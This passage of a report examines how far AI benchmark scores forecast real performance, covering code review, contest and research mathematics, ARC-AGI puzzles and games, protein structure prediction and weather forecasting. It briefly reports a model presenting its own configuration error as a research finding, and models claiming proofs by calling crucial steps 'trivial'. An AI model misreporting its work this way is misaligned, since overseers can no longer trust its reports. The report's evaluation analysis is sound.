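Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Clearer instructions about a project's conventions might have prevented many of the rejections, and some of the rejected changes may have needed only a few minutes of tidying. However, the benchmark's problems are small. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier and smaller METR study of code review. A high score on fixes of that size is weak evidence of how well a model would handle larger changes,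 in which there is more to get wrong.

### Direction, date and level

The rising scores correctly forecast the direction of change. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Dismissing the scores in 2025 because of the slowdown would have led to a badly wrong forecast for the following year. The maintainers' acceptance rates also rose. They seemed to rise about ten points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that difference is uncertain and mostly disappears when METR counts only the models that were the best at their release.

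The scores were less useful for predicting dates. The experts who forecast a time saving of nearly 40% in early 2025 were judging tools already on sale, so later progress does not make their forecast correct. AI tools may have since reached that saving, at least for some programmers, but nobody can say when, because the tasks that would have shown it dropped out of METR's second trial.

The score was too high as a forecast of the level of performance. By METR's adjusted measure, a model that passed the tests on 60% of the issues would have produced acceptable changes for only about 30%. These issues came from the benchmark itself, so the gap was entirely due to people judging the changes differently than the tests did. A new project would add distribution shift, and a job that starts with a vague request instead of a written issue would be a different type of task.

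The newest model METR tested in that study came out in 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better, so a company can't use the study's figures to decide how much to discount a score in late 2026.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six newer models on 11 tasks its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards they would use for an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

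Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. As with all-pass grading in law, someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes in partly successful work. Hong and colleagues add that the models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% does not mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A test that only checked whether the program ran would probably have missed this error. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try,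 and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, which people can use to forecast how models will rank. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 on this index. These scores suggested that the two models would perform about equally well, and they did on Epoch's tasks.

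A high place on the index did not mean that a model could do an employee's work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on tasks from Epoch. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees. Epoch's tasks are few and come from a single organisation, so the results could be quite different elsewhere.

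An overall index can also hide differences between fields. Although GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, Lee found it behind on software engineering, by 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering. Users' impressions don't establish which model is better at software engineering either. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". A software company choosing between these models would learn more from the software scores than from the overall index, and still more from having its programmers review each model's changes to the company's own code.

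## Contest mathematics and ARC puzzles: low scores that soon rose

In March 2025, language models that could match top students in contests with numerical answers scored under 5% on a contest that asks for proofs. In May, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. High scores on the easier tests were poor forecasts of scores on the harder ones. The low scores were also poor forecasts of later performance, since AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025 and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had passed 90% by July 2026.

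### Proofs instead of final answers

Each problem on the AIME, an American school contest, has a number as its answer. Students who do well can go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they have two days to write full proofs for six problems.

One of the 2025 USAMO problems shows the difference between finding an answer and proving it. Candidates had to find every *k* for which this calculation gives a whole number in every row of Pascal's triangle: raise each number in the row to the power *k*, add the results, and divide by how many numbers the row has. For the row 1, 2, 1, *k* = 1 gives 4/3, *k* = 2 gives 2, *k* = 3 gives 10/3 and *k* = 4 gives 6, so a reasonable guess is that *k* must be even. That guess is right, and it would earn full marks in a contest where only the answer is marked. At the USAMO, candidates must also prove that every even *k* works in every row.

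Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave language models the six problems within hours of their release. Each model tried each problem four times. The four judges had each been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two judges independently marked each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking guide the group had written from solutions it had checked. The maximum total was 42 points. The group later added newer models and also tried using language models as judges.

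| Model | Points from human judges | Points from o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The six models in the first round all scored under 5%. Even the best of the later models got most of its points from the two easiest problems. The most common fault was bad logic, and models often called a crucial step "trivial" instead of proving it. They claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof.

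Petrov and colleagues traced some of the faults to training. Developers had rewarded models for final answers that software could check and told them to box each answer. On the Pascal's triangle problem, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but boxed only the number 2.

The paper concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and suggested that existing training methods might be insufficient. The first claim was true of the models tested, but the second was a forecast, and the paper's own results already gave some reason to doubt it, because DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 2.0 to 12.6 points between two versions. Some of that gain may have come from exposure to the problems, since the newer version was released after they were public.

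### Gold medals four months later

The IMO, like the USAMO, sets six proof problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini officially reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites that announcement and a separate paper, which reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could also win gold when made to check and correct its own proofs repeatedly. A model of that name had earned a quarter of the points at the USAMO.

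By 2026 others could do this with published models. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model, and trained two specialist versions of it on olympiad proofs. Their system wrote candidate proofs, looked for errors in them, revised them and selected one to submit. It used no calculator, proof-checking software or internet access. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, which was enough for gold.

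Testers could also raise a score without any training by changing the harness. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points on the 2026 IMO problems in its maker's own coding agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn harness. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points from the same change, and Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both harnesses. Changing the harness was not always enough, since no weaker model solved the third problem in any of 18 runs.

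The gap of early 2025 was therefore real, but much of it came from what developers had rewarded and how testers ran the models. BERT had similarly failed on sentences about who paid whom, and that failure largely disappeared after McCoy and colleagues added the right kind of training data.

The best models also bluff less than they used to. Members of the same research group now run BrokenArXiv, a test in which models are asked to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of 168 answers. In 77 it said the claim was false, and in 91 it said it could not prove it. No model with downloadable weights scored higher than a model would by always declining to answer. The group has retired its contest tests, including one based on the 2026 USAMO, because of saturation and possible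 contamination.

### FrontierMath and "decades"

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians. At its release in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest problems for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

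In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. To write each one, a professor or postdoctoral researcher typically spent weeks on a small research project, then turned the result into a question whose answer software could check. Epoch wrote that some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026), but AI solved the last one 14 months later.

| System | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
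|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 48% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

Part of the jump in mid-2026 came from corrections to the test. An audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If the answer keys for all 19 were wrong, a perfect solver could have scored at most 62% on the original version.

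OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for more than half of Tier 4, so it could in principle have trained on them. The scores of earlier models show no sign of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI has and 55% of the 20 that it doesn't. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* found that OpenAI had never seen five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved.

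A test that checks only final answers may still not show how a model reached them. AI had solved three problems by Tier 4's launch, but its solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but unproved. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, told 量子位 that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. By then, Pantone found it hard to be surprised, because OpenAI's model was already attempting Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

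### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a different type of task from contest problems, because nobody knows the answer in advance and nobody has made sure, as a contest problem's author does, that a solution of reasonable length exists.

AI began to solve well-known open problems in 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several solved before the autumn. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5.

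On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Of these, 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), a history of the field, calls 2026 perhaps the most dramatic year in mathematics since Euclid and calls He's own 2024 survey "grossly outdated".

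A list of successes isn't enough to calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. For the October release, we know that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so its model got results on roughly 9%. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the most interesting and difficult ones still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each in Lean without human help, in one attempt with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

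The same model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on these problems in the same month, a bigger drop than the one from the AIME to the USAMO. Some of the drop may come from Lean, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in a form the computer accepts. The 3% may not be a lasting limit, since scores on Tier 4 rose from 5% at its launch, but a similar rise is not guaranteed. No one knows how hard these problems are, and some may have no short solution.

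First Proof uses questions that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published, which places it between the contests and the famous open problems. In June, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best system got six or seven out of ten basically right. In October, First Proof (2026) gave ten new problems to five systems and had 30 experts grade the anonymous answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that calls the same model many times, solved nine for $1,888. The experts also assessed citations, which contests do not test, and found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

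### How well contest scores forecast research

Contest scores correctly indicated the direction of progress. The near-perfect AIME results of early 2025 were a better guide to whether AI would soon do research mathematics than the proof scores from March.

They gave no help with the date. Four months separated the USAMO failure from an IMO gold medal, and 14 months separated the launch of Tier 4 from its saturation. Nothing in an AIME score could have told a forecaster to expect either interval, and Epoch, which had the problems in front of it, allowed for decades. (Other forecasters also misjudged mathematics benchmarks, as a later section describes.)

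AIME scores also gave no indication of which methods would lead to progress on proofs. That progress came from rewarding proofs as well as answers, and from systems that check and revise their own work. The cost was equally hard to predict. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result in the October release cost $100 to $1,000, so a mathematics department could afford to try many problems.

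Forecasts of models' rankings were more accurate, at least between tests of research-level mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues compared 28 models on Tier 4 and on ArXivMath, which takes questions from papers published in the previous few months, and found a correlation of 0.95. These forecasts were less reliable for formal proofs. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Claude Opus 5.5 on ArXivMath every month, but Opus led by 47.2% to 35.8% when the models had to write proofs in Lean.

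General benchmarks were a poorer guide to how far some models trailed others. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best models with downloadable weights were about four months behind the leaders. In October, First Proof tested a system built on one of them, Kimi K3, and found major errors in every answer it gave. The reviewers judged the system generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind in this kind of work.

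### An ARC puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

A simple rule might be that every object falls to the bottom. ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from March 2025, combines several rules. In one puzzle, the grid contains some coloured shapes and a rectangular frame with holes in it. The solver must crop the picture to the framed area, resize each shape, and put it into the hole with the same outline. A solver who misses any of these steps gets the puzzle wrong.

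ARC-AGI-1 was hard for AI for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score was only about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview version of o3, a model that can reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The second result cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

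In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise. People solved 75% of the puzzles they attempted, and each puzzle had been solved by at least two people.

The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The earlier 87.5% score came from a preview of o3 and is not a fair baseline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, whereas the released model had no direct training on ARC and less computation available. The fall from 53% to 3% is still a large drop, but by this report's definitions ARC-AGI-2 was a harder set for the same task type.

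*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, noted that all approaches did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and attributed this to "fundamental limitations" in combining known rules. But by December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified had already reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%, only five points below its score on ARC-AGI-1.

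Small teams caught up too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. The entry is open source and runs without an internet connection.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses a new type of task. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

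The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. If people typically need *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 1. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total is an average over all the games.

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so under the squared formula a model that finished every level just before the cutoff would still score about (1/5)², or 4%. The models scored below that because they failed at most levels.

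At least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it, which is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, does not mean by this that a typical person finishes all of them.

Scores then rose faster than on either earlier version. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month and GPT-6 Astra at 99.95% in September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

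### How the harness changed the score

The scores near 100% came from an adapted harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so they fit. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores when ARC Prize let it reason for different amounts of time.

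| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, changing the harness changed the score by 80 points with the same model and games. The run at maximum effort also cost less with the adapted harness, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

GPT-5.6's low score in July was also partly due to the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI said that when it kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5. The rise from 7.78% to 99.95% therefore reflects both a better model and better test conditions.

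The better score for forecasting depends on how the model will be used. For a company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra with its maker's memory features, it is the adapted score. ARC Prize prefers a common, minimal interface for comparing models from different developers, and argues that a truly general system should cope with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Other harnesses help only with the games their designers had in mind. Researchers built one after studying three public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. But on a further game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

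### A gap in transfer, and how quickly it closed

Each new version of ARC did expose a gap. Models that did well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 did not at first do well on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and many still don't. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and a DeepSeek model from October scores 78.1% and 5.81%. A buyer who expected either model to score about as high on the games as on the puzzles would have been badly wrong.

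Yet each gap closed once developers knew what the new test looked like, about 16 months after launch for ARC-AGI-2 and about six months after launch for ARC-AGI-3. Developers can train for a known format even if the test items stay secret. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts, millions of times over. The paper suggests that something like this happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3's reasoning, which used ARC's number code for colours although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

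The opening scores are also low because the designers, by their own account, look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A new version will therefore start with low scores even if models have become better at unfamiliar tasks in general, just as a model will look weak on a test made from its past mistakes.

GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to dismiss as training for the test. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so memorising the public set would not have been enough. The model also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. But a developer could still have trained a model on thousands of other games that come without instructions, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether one did.

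### Separating general gains from targeted training

The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with ARC-like games and one without, and compare them on the private games. Only a developer could do this. Comparing the two versions of o3 cannot replace this experiment, because they also differed in computation and other training.

Outsiders can check for targeted training by changing the form of the task. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that after o3's first result, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposed testing whether a model can handle variants of a puzzle, and the same concepts outside ARC. If a model has learned what "inside" and "outside" mean, it should also be able to use them in a written description of a room. A model trained specifically for the grids would score high on them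 and much lower elsewhere. *Schema* (2026) partly does this kind of check by testing an agent on ARC-AGI-3 and two other benchmarks.

Another useful measurement is a model's first score on a type of task that became public only after the model's training ended. If gains are general, these first scores should rise with each generation of models. Testers would have to choose the tasks without checking which ones current models fail, because choosing tasks for that reason would hide the improvement.

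Broad indices offer weaker evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, and Lee reports a rise from 162 to 166 on Epoch's index. Both gains look small beside the jump on ARC-AGI-3, and that difference would fit targeted training. But the scales are not comparable, and the change of harness accounts for part of the jump.

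In mathematics, the evidence for general gains is stronger. Nobody can train a model on the solution to an open problem, so the 2026 results required more than familiarity with a test. But mathematics is a field in which software can often check answers, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that reasoning models improve mainly in such fields. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, similarly calls the ARC result impressive but predicts many problems with open-ended work. Epoch's tests on its own staff's tasks support that prediction so far. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but did not meet the standard for an employee on any of Epoch's tasks.

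## Protein structure and weather: tests that forecast use in the field

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and AI systems can now predict many of these shapes from the order of the amino acids. Other AI systems predict the weather several days ahead, often more accurately than weather services' physical models. In both fields, systems that did well in tests also did well when scientists and forecasters used them. The scores predicted performance less well on related tasks, such as predicting how a drug binds to a protein. Researchers disagree about how well AI predicts record-breaking weather.

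### A contest with unpublished answers

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has compared prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories working out a protein's structure by experiment withhold the result while contestants predict it from the amino acid sequence. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues explain in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (2025) that researchers had previously tested their methods on published structures, so even careful ones could nudge their predictions towards the known answer.

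CASP's best-known accuracy score is the global distance test (GDT). Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and count how many amino acids lie close to their true positions. They use four limits: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.) If P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å, and so on, then

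GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

A prediction with 70%, 85%, 95% and 98% of its amino acids within the four limits scores 87.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. Researchers informally consider a score of about 90 comparable with an experiment, and the contest's organisers called its accuracy competitive with "the best experimental results". DeepMind later published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Biologists who relied on them made a level forecast, because they assumed AlphaFold would be about as accurate on their proteins as on those in the contest.

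### Checks against later experiments

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this forecast in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), using proteins whose structures other laboratories had released between December 2021 and May 2022. AlphaFold 2's training data had ended more than three years earlier. For 102 of these proteins, they mapped the electrons in the protein crystal without using the published structures, then checked whether the predicted atoms fitted the maps.

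Two experiments on the same protein also give slightly different structures, because the protein can pack into a crystal in more than one way, so Terwilliger and colleagues measured those differences too. In the table, the backbone is the protein's main chain, and side chains are the groups of atoms that stick out from it.

| | AlphaFold 2 and an experiment | Two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference in the backbone | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
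| Backbone positions more than 2 Å apart | about 10%* | 5% |
| Side chains in a different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly contradict the data | 7% | 2% |

\* Only the parts that AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence.

The predictions were very good, but "competitive with experiment" somewhat overstated their accuracy. Where a prediction and a published structure differed, the published structure fitted the data much better.

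AlphaFold also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, which helps users find likely errors. About 10% of amino acids with a confidence above 90 were more than 2 Å out of place. The share rose to 22% for a confidence of 80 to 90, 33% for 70 to 80 and 77% below 70. The proteins in this sample were unusually favourable, since 86% of their amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Many of the low-scoring parts of human proteins probably have no fixed shape, so an experiment would not show one either.

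The predictions quickly became useful in laboratories. In X-ray crystallography, a detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but not the phase of the waves, which researchers need to calculate the structure. They can often recover the phase by starting from a similar structure, and an AlphaFold prediction can serve as one. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where these predictions worked after every starting model from the public database of protein structures had failed. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a program from Terwilliger's group that automates the process by alternating between prediction and fitting to the data. The program reached a good fit for 102 of 215 fairly difficult structures. The predictions can contain errors in this use because researchers can correct them with the X-ray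 data.

### Mutations

A mutation that changes one amino acid can make a protein unstable or stop it working. A protein folds into a particular shape because that shape is stable, so a system that predicts shapes might also predict the effects of mutations. Pak, Markhieva and colleagues tested this in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability* (2023), using 1,154 mutations whose effects on stability other researchers had measured. They ran AlphaFold on each protein with and without the mutation and compared the change in AlphaFold's confidence score with the measured change in stability.

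The correlation was −0.17, so the confidence score accounted for about 3% of the variation in stability (0.17² ≈ 0.03). Confidence usually fell when a mutation made the protein less stable, but the size of the fall barely indicated how much stability the protein had lost. Confidence correlated just as weakly with the brightness of 796 mutants of a fluorescent protein.

AlphaFold's website had already warned that nobody had validated it for this purpose. Its confidence score estimates how accurately it has predicted a position, not how stable the protein is, so the test does not show that a system that builds on AlphaFold and learns about stability separately would fail. Pak and colleagues point out that such a system would have far less data to learn from. AlphaFold had about 150,000 experimental structures, each with thousands of atomic positions, whereas researchers had made only about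 10,000 measurements of how mutations affect stability.

Some later systems also make poor predictions for mutated proteins. In 2025 Masters and colleagues changed the amino acids around the place where a drug binds until there was no room for it. The systems still placed the drug there, with high confidence.

### Fitting drugs into proteins

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein, and chemists need to know exactly how a molecule sits there to improve it. Many people expected better protein structures to make this easier to predict. Karelina, Noh and Dror tested that expectation in *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?* (2023), using a family of receptors that 35% of US-approved drugs act on.

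AlphaFold 2 predicted the pockets well, with a median error of 1.3 Å, compared with 3.3 Å for an older method that copies the structure of a related protein. Karelina and colleagues then used docking software to try to fit molecules into the pockets. The software placed 15% of molecules correctly in AlphaFold's structures and 9% in the older method's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It placed 44% correctly in experimental structures, which scientists had determined with a different molecule in the pocket. For LSD and its main receptor, docking worked better in the older method's structure, even though AlphaFold's pocket was more accurate. Small errors in the wrong place can apparently block a molecule, and an average over the whole pocket does not reveal them.

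These low scores for placing known drugs made AlphaFold 2 look less useful for finding new ones than it was. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* describes a search for molecules that activate a receptor called TAAR1. Of 30 molecules researchers picked with AlphaFold's structure, 18 worked, compared with 7 of 32 picked with an older kind of model. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites other searches in which AlphaFold's structures led to as many good molecules as experimental structures did. It suggests that AlphaFold may predict a different but realistic shape of the pocket, which suits different molecules.

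AlphaFold 3, from 2024, and similar systems predict the structure of a protein and a drug molecule together, a method called cofolding. The 2024 round of CASP included unpublished structures from drug companies. Contestants could not yet use AlphaFold 3, but Gilson and colleagues ran it afterwards. It averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 for contacts between protein and drug, compared with 0.69 for the best contestant.

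Much of this skill depends on having similar examples in the training data. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems on 2,600 combinations of protein and small molecule that became public after the systems' training data ended. The less a combination resembled anything in the training data, the less accurate the predictions were. The systems usually found the right pocket, but often failed when a molecule bound there in an unfamiliar way. A newer system, Boltz-2, was trained on over 25,000 more structures, so more of the test cases resembled its training data, but it did no better on the unfamiliar ones.

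Confidence scores do not always reveal these failures. *Stable simulations do not guarantee functional engagement* reports five AlphaFold 3 predictions of how the drug seladelpar fits the receptor PPARγ. Four put the drug in the wrong orientation, and the only one close to the experimental result had the lowest confidence score.

A correct protein structure does not show how strongly a drug binds. CASP contestants also ranked molecules by binding strength, and the best achieved a rank correlation of 0.42 with the laboratory measurements. Gilson and colleagues estimate that errors in those measurements would limit a perfect method to about 0.73. When they gave contestants the experimental structures, the rankings did not improve.

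According to reviewers of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, cofolding was better at placing known molecules, while docking was better at choosing which new ones to test. A chemist may therefore need different tools for different steps.

### Scoring a weather forecast

Researchers test a weather model on the past by giving it the state of the atmosphere on a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. They usually take the record of what happened from a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a physical model to fill the gaps between weather stations. The most common reanalysis, ERA5, covers the whole globe.

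A standard measure of accuracy is the root mean square error, or RMSE. For *n* forecasts,

RMSE = √(sum of (forecast − actual)² / *n*).

Suppose a model's temperature forecasts for four towns are wrong by 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees. The squared errors add up to 28, their mean is 7, and the RMSE is √7, or about 2.6 degrees. This is higher than the average error of 2 degrees because squaring gives the large error more weight.

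The leading physical model is HRES, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It calculates the movement of the atmosphere from equations, whereas AI models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather learn from decades of past weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing the models on all weather over land in 2020, a year outside the AI models' training data. GraphCast and a Chinese model, FuXi, had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast lengths, though Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly every length.

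### From tests to daily forecasts

Results like these suggested that AI would also forecast tomorrow's weather well, so on 25 February 2025 ECMWF began running its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), every day alongside its physical one. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

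The first version gave a single forecast. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that early AI models tended to produce smooth maps that lacked the small features of real weather. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) again reported gains of up to 20%, including for surface temperature.

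The centre has kept improving AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the new version scored better than the previous one for the upper atmosphere. The 2026 upgrade added forecasts of waves and snow cover. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, also report that accuracy improved.

These are ECMWF's own figures, and "up to 20%" describes the best results, not the average. But ECMWF also develops the physical model, so it has less reason than an AI company to exaggerate. It has kept that model and upgraded it alongside AIFS in 2026. AIFS still takes its starting conditions from the physical system. According to ECMWF, AIFS also uses a coarser grid, with squares about 28 km across compared with 9 km in the physical model.

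### Why these tests were good guides

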